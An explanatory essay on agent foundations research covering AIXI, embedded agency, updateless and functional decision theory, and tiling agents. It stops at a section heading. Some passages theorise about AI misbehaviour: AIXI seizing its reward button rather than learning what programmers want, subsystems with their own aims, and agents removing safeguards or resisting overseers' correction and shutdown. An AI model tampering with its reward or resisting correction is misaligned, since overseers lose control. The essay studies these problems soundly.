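# Agent foundations research in AI safety: four programmes, the mathematics they need and how to prepare for them

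## What agent foundations studies and the ideas it starts from

Agent foundations is mathematical research on what agents are, how they should reason and decide, and when people can trust them. It is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. Loosely, an agent is anything whose behaviour makes sense as the pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a chess program or a firm. Much of the field's work goes into finding definitions precise enough to prove theorems about.

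One question in agent foundations is what makes a system an agent. The independent researcher Alex Altair, in *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), describes an agent roughly as something that maximises a utility function, holds a model of the world and has a boundary with inputs and outputs. Altair keeps a list of difficult cases for testing definitions: a ball rolling down a hill, a cap that keeps water in a bottle, and biological evolution. The ball reaches the bottom from many starting points, which looks a little like aiming, and a good definition has to explain the difference. Researchers also study how an agent should reason when it is a small part of the world it reasons about, and what would justify trusting an agent, especially one more capable than the people who built it.

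Agent foundations connects most closely to AI safety on the question of whether a system can be trusted. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue that testing alone cannot justify that trust. They cite an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm, a search that breeds and mutates designs, was meant to produce an oscillator. It instead turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. They say that being confident in a system outside the test setting requires knowing precisely what problem it is meant to solve and why this particular system should solve it. They take as their model Claude Shannon's 1950 description of an ideal chess player, which searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can search that tree, but programmers can use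 the description to understand what a practical chess program approximates. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description for intelligence in general.

The work is therefore nearly all definitions and proofs. Altair, in *Agent foundations* (2025), compares it to the theory of computation, much of which people worked out by thought rather than experiment. In a long reply under the essay, a reader objects that computation may be unusual in having such a neat theory, and that researchers can test a theory of agency on humans and today's AI models. The objection has more force against some programmes than others, because experiments can refute a claim about which concepts trained networks form but mostly can't refute a claim about what an ideal agent should do.

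### Probability, utility and policy

A few ideas from probability and economics run through everything that follows, and a decision about an umbrella is enough to show them.

A *probability distribution* gives each possibility a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.3 for rain and 0.7 for dry, and the numbers add up to 1. An agent's *prior* is the distribution it holds before it sees any evidence, and its *posterior* is the one it holds afterwards. To calculate the posterior using Bayes' rule, the agent multiplies each prior probability by the chance of the evidence under that possibility, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If dark clouds precede 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones, an agent that sees clouds gets 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for rain and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for dry, so its posterior probability of rain is 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63.

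*Utility* is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome, for example 10 for staying dry with free hands, 6 for carrying an umbrella in any weather, and 0 for a soaking. *Expected utility* is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. Before the agent looks at the sky, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 = 7, which is higher than the 6 for carrying it. After the agent sees clouds, the expected utility of leaving it drops to about 3.7, so carrying it is better. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take after each possible observation, here "carry it if cloudy, leave it if clear". A *latent variable* is a quantity in a model of the world that the agent infers rather than observes directly, such as the weather front that brings both the clouds and the rain.

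### AIXI, the idealised agent

The standard ideal combines these pieces. The agent starts with a prior over the ways the world might be, updates it by Bayes' rule, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. That leaves open which prior to start from. Ray Solomonoff's answer, in the 1960s, was to include every hypothesis that a computer program can express and to give shorter programs more weight. Hutter, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), joined that prior to decision theory. The resulting agent, AIXI, chooses its action at step k like this:

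$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal computer, which can run any program. Each program q is a candidate world that takes in the agent's actions a and puts out observations o and rewards r. The last sum keeps only the programs whose output matches the history in question and weights each by 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so a 10-bit program counts eight times as much as a 13-bit one. The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the final step m. The alternating sums and maxima work back from that step to the present choice, averaging over what the world might do next and picking the agent's best reply. As Hutter explains in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012),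 AIXI learns by excluding programs that disagree with what has happened. No computer can run AIXI, and Hutter, who calls it a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, grants that it is more a definition than an algorithm.

The main complaint against AIXI is that it stands outside the world it acts on. It also cannot be run, but that matters less, since nobody can run Shannon's chess player either. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) picture AIXI as Alexei, who is playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only through the screen, acts on it only through the controller, can hold every possible game in his head, and never has to think about himself. They call such agents dualistic. Their other character, Emmy, is an *embedded agent*. She is part of the world she reasons about and is trying to change, and she is smaller than it.

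### Four places where the ideal breaks

Demski and Garrabrant sort Emmy's difficulties under four headings, and warn that the four are entangled.

The first heading is decision theory. AIXI decides by feeding each possible action into its model and comparing the results. Emmy's own action, however, is a fact about the world that she may be able to work out in advance. If she is certain that she will not take action B, then B has probability zero, and calculating her expected utility given B requires dividing by zero.

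Replacing probability with logic does not help, as a small example shows. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. It knows its own source code and searches for a proof of some sentence of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds a proof with x larger than y, it takes the 5; otherwise it takes the 10. One such sentence is "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". If a proof of it existed, the agent would find the proof and take the 5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an if-statement with a false condition counts as true. A proof of the sentence would therefore make the sentence true, and the agent's own logic can prove this. Löb's theorem states that a logical system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. So the proof does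 exist, and an agent that searches for long enough takes the 5 instead of the 10.

Copies of an agent raise another problem. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two identical programs each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But because the programs are identical, they will make the same choice, and both do better if that choice is to cooperate. It is unclear whether Emmy should reason as if she controls one of the programs or both.

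The second heading, embedded world-models, covers the problems Emmy faces because she is too small to hold a full model of her world. Bayes' rule requires a complete description of every candidate world, and she has no room for even one. The truth is therefore missing from her hypotheses, which is called non-realizability. She then loses guarantees that hold for a Bayesian learner, and her beliefs may swing back and forth for ever. She also cannot work out everything that follows from what she already believes. She has to use coarse models of tables and chairs, which may not match finer models of atoms. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate that mismatch with a machine whose goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where "diamond" means a certain arrangement of atoms. If the machine's model of the world is a program simulating quantum physics, the goal has no meaning until something locates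 the atoms in that model.

The third heading, robust delegation, covers agents that improve themselves or build others. Emmy must judge a successor cleverer than she is without being able to predict its every move. The successor's task is no easier, and Demski and Garrabrant compare it to an adult trying to serve the goals of a toddler, who may not have coherent goals. Rewards are also a poor way to convey what one wants. If programmers press a button to reward AIXI whenever it pleases them, AIXI gets more reward by seizing the button than by working out what they want.

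The last problem is subsystem alignment. An agent's parts may have aims of their own, particularly if the agent found those parts by searching for whatever worked. Evolution, for example, selected for reproduction and produced humans, who want many other things. Testing is weak protection against this problem. Suppose a program must only ever print 1, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Among programs of a given length that eventually print a 0, the longest run of 1s before the first 0 grows with program length faster than any computable function. No practical run of good behaviour can therefore show that an arbitrary program is safe. This argument assumes that nobody can understand the code, an assumption that transparency research tries to remove.

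Some of this damage looks repairable within Hutter's framework. The obvious repair is to apply the universal prior to the whole history, including actions, so that the agent also predicts its own behaviour. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved that this version can fail to learn about a very simple environment in which the reward always equals the agent's last action. The proof relies on adversarially chosen actions, which the agent itself might never choose, so it doesn't show that the agent would behave badly. The prior's probabilities also add up to slightly less than 1, and Wyeth and Hutter found that rescaling them to add up to 1 restores learning in every deterministic computable environment.

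They think more highly of reflective oracles. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can. A reflective oracle answers questions about machines that consult that same oracle, and it randomises wherever a definite answer would produce a paradox. The agent and its world can then be machines of the same kind. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues build on this idea in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which describes agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. Such an agent cooperates with its twin because its choice is evidence about what the twin will do. But all the agents built on reflective oracles have unlimited computing power, so the problem of being smaller than the world remains.

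### From one institute to several programmes

The name comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley. By its own account, MIRI began in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, turned to the alignment problem around 2003, and made agent foundations its focus from 2013. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) announced Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, which came out that December under an earlier title, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. From 2017 to 2020 the institute put most of its effort into engineering-heavy research, which Soares later judged to have largely failed, and in 2023 it turned to policy and public communication. MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of that June. Its founders had come to doubt that such work would yield significant results in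 time.

By then much of the work was going on elsewhere. The *Agent Foundations* page on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this research appears, lists work on infra-Bayesianism, updateless decision theory, tiling and natural latents by people in several groups.

Agent foundations researchers do not all expect their work to produce a single theory. In *We are confused about agency* (2026), Cole Wyeth objects to the field's habit of repeating that phrase and compares agency to biological life, which has some general principles and a great many particular mechanisms. Wyeth sees no reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited computing power. A critic replied that expected utility maximisation has enough anomalies to suggest that a better theory remains to be found. If Wyeth is right, each programme below should be judged on its own problem, and progress in one may not help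 the others.

- Updateless decision theory and tiling, taken together here, try to prove that an agent does best by taking the action its prior would have wanted it to commit to, and that such an agent has no motive to change this in itself or its successors; they address decision theory and robust delegation.
- Infra-Bayesianism tries to prove that an agent can learn to act well when none of its hypotheses describes the world completely, which is the central trouble with embedded world-models.
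- Natural abstractions research tries to prove that, under stated conditions, two minds modelling the same data must use latent variables that translate into each other, which bears on world-models and on how to point a successor at a goal.
- Eliciting latent knowledge looks for a way to make an AI system report what it knows when no human can check the answer, or for a proof that some class of methods must fail, and so belongs with delegation and with the transparency of subsystems.

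The classification is loose. Eliciting latent knowledge grew out of machine learning research as a question about trained neural networks, and people often count it separately from agent foundations. However, Demski and Garrabrant list the problem it developed from, "informed oversight", under robust delegation. Eliciting latent knowledge also shares with natural abstractions the difficulty that what a human asks about may have no exact counterpart among the variables an AI uses.

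## Updateless decision theory: choosing as the prior would have wanted

Newcomb's problem is the best-known case on which decision theories disagree. A predictor with an excellent record sets two boxes in front of an agent. One box is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes and left. The agent can take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing).

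The two standard theories give opposite advice. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) tells the agent to take the action that would be the best news, counting everything the action is evidence for. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) tells it to take the action with the best effects. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, writes the two rules like this:

$$\text{EDT: } \arg\max_a E(U \mid A=a) \qquad\qquad \text{CDT: } \arg\max_a E(U(a))$$

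Here A is the action and U is the utility. The first expectation is the average utility among cases in which the agent does a. In the second, U(a) is the utility the agent would get if an outside intervention set its action to a and left everything the action doesn't cause unchanged.

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. Under the evidential rule, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so an EDT agent takes one box, as it would for any accuracy above 50.05%. A CDT agent reasons that the opaque box is full with some probability q, which nothing it does now can change. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is, so the CDT agent takes both boxes.

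An agent following *updateless decision theory* (UDT) takes the action that would have been best to commit to in advance, judged by its prior. Before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, a commitment to one-box is worth $990,000, so a UDT agent one-boxes. Simulated infra-Bayesian agents also find the best policy in a version of the problem with smaller prizes, according to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026).

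UDT and EDT recommend different choices if both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. The EDT agent takes both boxes, because it already knows the million is there and taking both gets it an extra $1,000. The UDT agent still takes only the box with the million, because the agents who would do that on seeing the million are the ones who usually get to see it.

### Counterfactual mugging

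Most of the argument about UDT concerns a stranger case. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses a version in which a perfect predictor called Omega flips a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. On tails, Omega gives the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads, and nothing otherwise. The agent knows all this.

Before the coin is flipped, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45, and the policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. But the agent acts only after the coin has come up heads, when paying loses $10 and gains nothing. CDT and EDT agents update on the coin and refuse, while a UDT agent pays.

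| Agent | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent, million visible | Counterfactual mugging, after heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | takes both | takes both | refuses |
| Evidential | takes one | takes both | refuses |
| Updateless | takes one | takes one | pays |

Before the coin flip, a CDT or EDT agent would choose to sign a contract binding it to pay. Without a contract, it refuses to pay when asked. Decision theorists call this departure from an earlier plan *dynamic inconsistency*, and UDT's supporters count it against the older theories.

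An agent can refuse to pay without being dynamically inconsistent, as a reader points out in the discussion under Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. A "sophisticated" chooser, in the academic sense, foresees that it will refuse, never plans to pay, and so never departs from its plan. It is dynamically consistent and still gets only the $0 policy. The demand that favours UDT is stronger, namely that an agent should have no use for commitments. In the same discussion Wei Dai, who invented UDT, asks whether an agent that could rewrite its own decision theory would keep the one it has. A CDT agent would not, even in Newcomb's problem. If it expected a predictor to examine it tomorrow, it would rewrite itself today to one-box. Demski and colleagues have proved, under strong assumptions, that UDT agents have no motive to modify themselves. The reader wonders whether the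 stronger demand begs the question, because an agent that always acts as if it had committed will obviously never need to commit.

### How an agent can learn without updating

Dai proposed the theory in a 2009 LessWrong post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. The post describes decisions from the point of view of an AI's decision algorithm, S, which receives all its memories and sense data as an input X and must return an output Y. The universe is a program that calls S in various places. S returns the same output at every call with input X, including any that a predictor runs. So S works out, for each possible output, how the programs it cares about would run, and returns the output with the highest expected utility. In the mugging, the universe program calls S once in the heads branch, where the money leaves the agent's account, and once in the tails branch, as part of Omega's prediction.

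This procedure never uses Bayes' rule, but an agent that follows it usually acts as if it had updated. In the umbrella decision, the prior gives clouds with rain a probability of 0.24 and clouds without rain 0.14. To choose what to do on seeing clouds, the UDT agent compares carrying the umbrella, which contributes 0.38 × 6 = 2.28 to expected utility, with leaving it, which contributes 0.14 × 10 = 1.4. Clear mornings add the same amount to both options, because nothing the agent does under cloud affects them. Dividing both numbers by 0.38, the probability of clouds, gives the 6 and 3.7 that a Bayesian would compare, so the decision is the same. The two methods lead to different decisions only when an action taken after one observation changes what happens, or how likely things are, in branches where the agent observes something else, as happens when a predictor is involved.

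### One action at a time, or the whole policy

Dai's first version, now known as UDT 1.0, chooses a separate action for each observation:

$$\pi^*(o) := \arg\max_{a \in A_o} E_p\big(u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\big)$$

Here o is what the agent has observed, A_o is the set of actions open to it, u is utility, π* is the agent's own policy, and p is the prior. An ordinary Bayesian would use the posterior instead of p.

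A UDT 1.0 agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone tells the agent that this is the first time and asks it to press a red or a green button, then erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent knows throughout that it gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. Being told "first time" and being told "second time" are different observations, so UDT 1.0 treats them as different decisions. Let g be the probability that the other instance presses green, and suppose the agent's own press is no evidence about it. Green is then worth 10g and red is worth 5(1 − g), so green is better only if g is more than one third. An agent whose prior puts g below one third in both decisions presses red twice and collects $5. It was right that the other instance would probably not press green,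 but it missed the other $5 only because it expected this. A prior that links the two presses closely enough avoids the problem, but UDT 1.0 does not require such a prior.

Dai's repair in 2010, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy at once:

$$\pi^* := \arg\max_{\pi \in \Pi} E_p\big(u \mid \pi^* = \pi\big)$$

Π is the set of all policies. The button case has four. Choosing green twice is worth $10, choosing red twice is worth $5, and the two mixed policies are worth nothing. UDT 1.1 always chooses green twice. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes how such an agent would run. The agent scores every possible map from inputs to outputs before looking at any input, keeps the best one, and from then on only looks up the output for each input.

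Choosing a whole policy at once takes a lot of computation, because with just two actions and 20 possible observations there are more than a million policies. Demski and colleagues think nobody could build a powerful agent that settles everything in one calculation, since a realistic agent has to do new thinking when it meets a new situation. They therefore prefer to work with UDT 1.0 and look for conditions under which its instances coordinate.

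### What counts as doing well

Academic critics have mostly targeted functional decision theory (FDT), which is closely related to UDT. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and ask which output would be best. They argue that FDT agents get more utility than CDT agents in Newcomb's problem, and more than both CDT and EDT agents in some other problems. Several of the critics' objections also apply to UDT.

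The philosopher William MacAskill's objection, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), uses a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent slowly to death. A long-dead predictor left a note explaining that she put the bomb there because she predicted the agent would take Right. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion (10²⁴). FDT and UDT both tell the agent to take Left. Judged in advance, the policy of taking Left saves $100 in all but one of 10²⁴ cases, so it is the better policy unless the agent would give up more than $10²⁶ to avoid that death. MacAskill thinks this is absurd advice for someone who can see the bomb. He proposes instead the principle that an agent who is certain of its situation and of each action's outcome should take the action with the best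 outcome.

The principle also forbids paying in the counterfactual mugging and taking only one box when the million is visible. Anyone who accepts the principle has already rejected updatelessness, so Bomb is better evidence of how much an agent can lose by following the theory than of a mistake in the theory's reasoning.

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that whether FDT agents do better depends on which agents are compared. Among people being blackmailed for $1 over a ruinous secret, those who pay do better, but among all people, those known never to pay may do better because blackmailers leave them alone. Schwarz grants that an engineer building an agent for a whole lifetime would care about the second comparison, but notes that an environment could equally well punish FDT agents for being FDT agents.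 The engineer could also build a CDT agent with some pride or concern for others, which would refuse blackmail and cooperate with its twin because it wants to. It would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz says that problem almost never arises in a world like ours. That claim is weaker for software, which other programs can copy and inspect.

Sjölander finds the same gap across the whole field. Writers on both sides declare that one theory gets Newcomb's problem right without defining what performing well means. Sjölander proposes measuring a theory by the utility that would result if someone enforced it across an entire population, which is close to the engineer's view. But this standard is a choice, and a defender of CDT doesn't have to accept it.

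One of Schwarz's complaints about FDT largely does not apply to UDT. FDT has the agent suppose that a mathematical function returned a different value from the one it does, and there is no good account of how to suppose a mathematical falsehood, since anything follows from one. The UDT formulas above only condition on "I do a", as EDT does. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) sorts theories by whether they update and by whether they are evidential, causal or functional, and finds that updateless evidential theories avoid FDT's difficulty. Updateless causal theories also one-box, but an agent using one defects against its twin because its choice of policy has no effect on the twin's.

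The evidential kind inherits a problem case from EDT, the smoking lesion. A genetic lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, while smoking, in the usual version, is harmless. Refusing to smoke is then evidence that one doesn't have the lesion, but it doesn't improve one's health. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* notes that philosophers question whether the problem is coherent, whereas Sjölander uses it as a running example because it seems relatively uncontroversial.

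### A prior the agent may regret

The mugging makes UDT look good because the story includes a fair coin and everyone assumes that the agent's prior gives it even odds. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) presents a less favourable case. Suppose Omega returns every week to ask for $100 against a possible $10,000, and every offer depends on the same coin flip, which the agent lost long ago. Before the flip, agreeing to each week's payment had an expected value of $4,950, so a UDT agent pays for ever. By the hundredth week, many people would feel that they were paying for the sake of a world that never existed.

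Demski's other case is Lizard World, whose inhabitants reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way. Suppose an agent's prior gives even odds to Earth and to Lizard World. Paying Omega on Earth is worth $45, so if the lizards offer more than $45, the agent refuses muggings on Earth, even once it is clear that there are no lizards. If the odds of Lizard World are only one in a thousand, a reward of about $45,000 has the same effect. An agent needs a broad prior to learn which world it is in, but a broad prior includes many worlds like this one. Demski concludes that a UDT agent with such a prior will probably fail to learn, meaning that what it finds out won't change what it does.

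As a remedy, Demski considers letting the prior change over time. At time t, the agent applies UDT using its beliefs from some earlier time, which also advances without limit. If that earlier time advances slowly, the agent should still be able to pay in muggings on new coins, but it eventually stops paying for the old coin.

A defender of the original theory can answer that UDT departs from the best play in the actual world only when the prior gives a good reason, and that an agent that updates will again wish it had committed. Demski replies that a reason drawn from a prior is good only if the prior is good. Designers might want to give an AI their own prior and have narrowed it down to two candidates, one of which would lead to disaster if judged by the other. They would want the AI to find out which is right and drop the other, rather than weigh both forever. People are in the same position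 with their own priors. The reply is persuasive, but UDT still needs a rule for which beliefs to revise and which to hold fixed, and Demski doesn't claim to have one.

### Races to commit

Updateless agents gain from having already settled on a policy when others examine it, which gives them a reason to settle early. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other then has to swerve. Each driver therefore wants to commit first, perhaps before thinking much, but if both commit, they crash.

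Macé, Clifton and Kollin's *Open-minded updatelessness* gives an example in which Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who foresees her policy and responds to it. She gets 0 if she drives on and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves while the predictor drives on, and −10 in a crash. The policy of always driving on earns her 0, because the predictor foresees it and swerves. Then she realises that some predictors might be crazy and drive on regardless, a possibility she had never conceived of. If the predictor is crazy with probability c, always driving on is worth −10c, and swerving whenever the predictor drives on is worth −1, so she should swerve if c is above one tenth.

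An agent that ignores the new possibility keeps to a plan it made before it had thought of that possibility. Macé and colleagues prefer an open-minded agent, which works out what prior it should have started with, given everything it can now conceive of, and follows the policy that this prior favours. But if Alice is such an agent, a sane predictor can exploit her by deliberately driving on, which makes her think of crazy predictors and swerve. They show that no rule can always be both optimal by the revised prior and safe from this kind of exploitation. They choose optimality, so anyone who can influence what Alice thinks of still has some power over her.

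Soto sees a general trade-off between learning and keeping a strategic advantage. An agent that lets its action depend on a fact can respond well to the fact, but it also gives influence over that action to anyone who controls or predicts the fact. Yudkowsky objected that this misdescribes the theory. He wrote that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because learning, for such an agent, just means reacting to news as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said that the difficulty is deciding in advance which facts one's actions should depend on. The answer varies with the prior, so two updateless agents with different priors can adopt policies that conflict.

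Greater intelligence may not help agents with different priors coordinate. Soto compares the task to beating a copy of oneself at Go, which gets no easier as one improves. Yudkowsky's point does show that an agent needn't fear learning new information, but it doesn't show that agents with different priors will coordinate. Soto had seen no convincing argument that they will.

### Priors over mathematics

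Omega could use a distant digit of π instead of a coin. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit is uncertain about it, and UDT seems to require the agent to act on that uncertainty even after doing the calculation. But it's unclear what the prior would be. In 2009 Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and called handling logical uncertainty an open problem. The best available model is logical induction, a method by Garrabrant and colleagues for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Its early probabilities can be almost anything, because the agent has done so little computation by then. Demski and colleagues call such a prior "terrible", and committing to the policy that looks best under it makes little sense.

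They take some hope from a variant of the mugging in which the coin has an unknown bias and Omega first shows the agent some practice flips. If Omega predicts what the agent would do after seeing those same flips, UDT 1.1 tells the agent to estimate the chance h of heads and to pay if 100(1 − h) is more than 10h, that is, if h is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should pay whatever flips it saw. So a UDT agent uses evidence exactly where the predictor does. An agent that treated its own calculations this way could, in most situations, rely on what it had worked out, and a bad prior would do less harm. Nobody has yet found the conditions on a logical prior that would produce this behaviour, partly because it isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent merely thinks for longer.

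A reader of Soto's essay suggested that agents update on everything they compute and be updateless only about what they observe. Thinking would then never put an agent at a disadvantage by its own judgment, and the agent could still cooperate in the more common Newcomb-like problems. Soto answered that the line between computing and observing may not be sharp, and that other agents may decline to follow the rule if they see an advantage in committing before they think. The reader was willing to accept small losses in muggings over digits of π, and asked for a realistic bargaining problem in which an agent needs to be updateless about logic. Being updateless about logic seemed to the reader to do harm in the races Soto had described.

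## Tiling agents: when an agent can trust its successor

An agent that can rewrite its own code, or build a program to take over from it, has to judge whether the new version will act well. A set of properties *tiles* if an agent that has them is not motivated to change them in itself or its successors. The word comes from floor tiles, because the same pattern should repeat from one version of the agent to the next. If a safeguard doesn't tile, the agent would remove it given the chance.

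Demski and colleagues define tiling in terms of trust between two moments of decision. One agent trusts another if it would choose not to modify the other when given the chance. The two agents can be the same AI on Monday and on Tuesday. They can also be a person and an AI, which turns tiling into the alignment problem, or an AI and its overseers, in which case trust means letting them correct the AI or shut it down. A property rarely tiles by itself, because any argument that the agent will keep it relies on other facts about the agent, which have to tile too.

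### Proofs about proofs

The oldest work on tiling concerns agents that act only on what they can prove. A formal theory is a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving further statements. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a theory of the whole numbers. A proof is a finite string of symbols, so a number can encode it, and "there is a proof of P", written □P, becomes a statement about numbers. PA can therefore prove things about what it can prove. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, distinguishes □P, a sentence PA can use in its own proofs, from PA ⊢ P, the claim people make from outside PA that it proves P.

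Mathematicians believe that whatever PA proves is true. It would be natural for PA to prove this about itself, one statement at a time, in the form "if P is provable, then P". Löb's theorem, which the five-and-ten example used earlier, says that PA can do so only when it already proves P:

$$\text{if } PA \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } PA \vdash P$$

The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Suppose PA proves □P → P. We can then argue inside PA that if S is provable, so are "if S is provable, then P" and "S is provable". Together these make P provable, and P then follows from □P → P. So PA proves "if S is provable, then P", which is equivalent to S, and therefore PA proves S. It then also proves that S is provable, and so it proves P.

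If P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □P → P amounts to the statement that PA is consistent. A theory that proves its own consistency therefore proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent takes an action only if its theory T proves that the action is safe, and it is considering a successor that will follow the same rule with the same theory. The agent can't list the successor's future actions, so it has to reason about them in general. It knows the successor will prove each action safe in T before taking it, but to conclude that the action is safe, it also needs what T proves to be true. This requires T to prove "if it is provable that action b is safe, then b is safe" for every action b. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is safe, including unsafe ones. If T also proves that some action is unsafe, it is inconsistent.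 A sound theory therefore can't prove the required statement for every action, and the agent can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in 2013. One partial remedy is a sequence of theories, each of which adds to the previous one the axiom that everything the previous theory proves is true. An agent using the hundredth theory can approve a successor using the ninety-ninth. But each generation has a weaker theory than its parent, which suits self-improvement poorly, and after a hundred generations the agent can't approve any successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found technical constructions in which agents can keep approving successors indefinitely, but conceded that these only partly solve the puzzle.

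A related limit applies when people trust machines. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume it is accurate. They prove that for any accurate and trusted system, there are problems that a human can easily and provably solve but the system cannot. The theorem does not cover systems that are allowed even rare mistakes.

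The obstacle also disappears if some part of the system never changes. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes that when programs inspect and modify themselves, each modification should carry a proof. If a fixed checker examines those proofs, its theory never has to prove its own soundness, because the checker is never replaced. People need their own reasons to trust the checker, and the system can't improve it.

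### A program that accepts itself

Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) gets past the obstacle in a toy problem. A program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate, or whether it accepts some program Y, whose source code it can read, as its successor. Its makers want every chain of successors to keep taking the chocolate. A program counts as good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors.

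The obvious design accepts a program Y exactly when its theory proves that Y is good. A program with this design is good if its theory is sound, but it can't accept itself, because its theory would have to prove that every provably good program is good. Suppose it did, and let Y be a bad program, such as one that refuses chocolate. The theory would then prove "if it is provable that Y is good, then Y is good", so by Löb's theorem it would prove that Y is good, which is false.

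Payor's change is to the definition of good:

$$\text{Good}(X) \iff X \text{ takes the chocolate, and } \Box\,\text{Good}(Y) \text{ for every } Y \text{ that } X \text{ accepts}$$

The program now accepts Y exactly when □Good(Y) holds. To prove itself good, it has to prove that it takes the chocolate, which it does, and that whenever □Good(Y) holds, □Good(Y) holds. The second condition is trivial, so the program accepts itself. It also accepts the original program and every successor that the original would have accepted.

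The program has proved only that a proof will exist at each step of the chain, not that its distant successors will take the chocolate. To conclude that they will, the people running the program have to believe that the theory is sound. The method is also brittle, as Payor says. Some successor might search for a proof that its own successor can be proved good. Such a program is harmless if the theory is sound, but Payor's program rejects it because accepting it would require trusting the theory's claims about what it can prove.

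Löb's theorem can also help agents trust each other. Levine describes FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Let P be "both FairBots cooperate". If P is provable, each FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so PA proves □P → P, and by Löb's theorem it proves P. The two programs need not be exact copies to cooperate, and a FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided PA proves only truths about what the programs do. This works because FairBot relies on □P → P only for a single sentence that turns out to be true, whereas the agent with a successor needed it for every sentence of a certain kind, including false ones.

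### The Vingean principle

An agent needs a theory of trust because it can't foresee, and so can't check, everything a more capable successor will do. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its moves, or they would have been as good at chess as it was. The article *Vingean reflection* explains that they were still justified in believing that it was trying to win and was good at it, because they understood how it searched the tree of possible games.

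Yudkowsky and Herreshoff turned this into a requirement, the Vingean principle: a tiling result must allow for an agent that cannot predict what the agent it trusts will do. The principle is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote about the difficulty of imagining minds cleverer than one's own. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Fallenstein and Soares on the same problem. In a formal proof, the principle means that the successor's actions appear only in general statements, such as "for every action it takes, there is a proof that the action is safe". Payor's program meets this requirement, but agents that use reflective oracles to predict one another perfectly do not.

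### Tiling by expected utility

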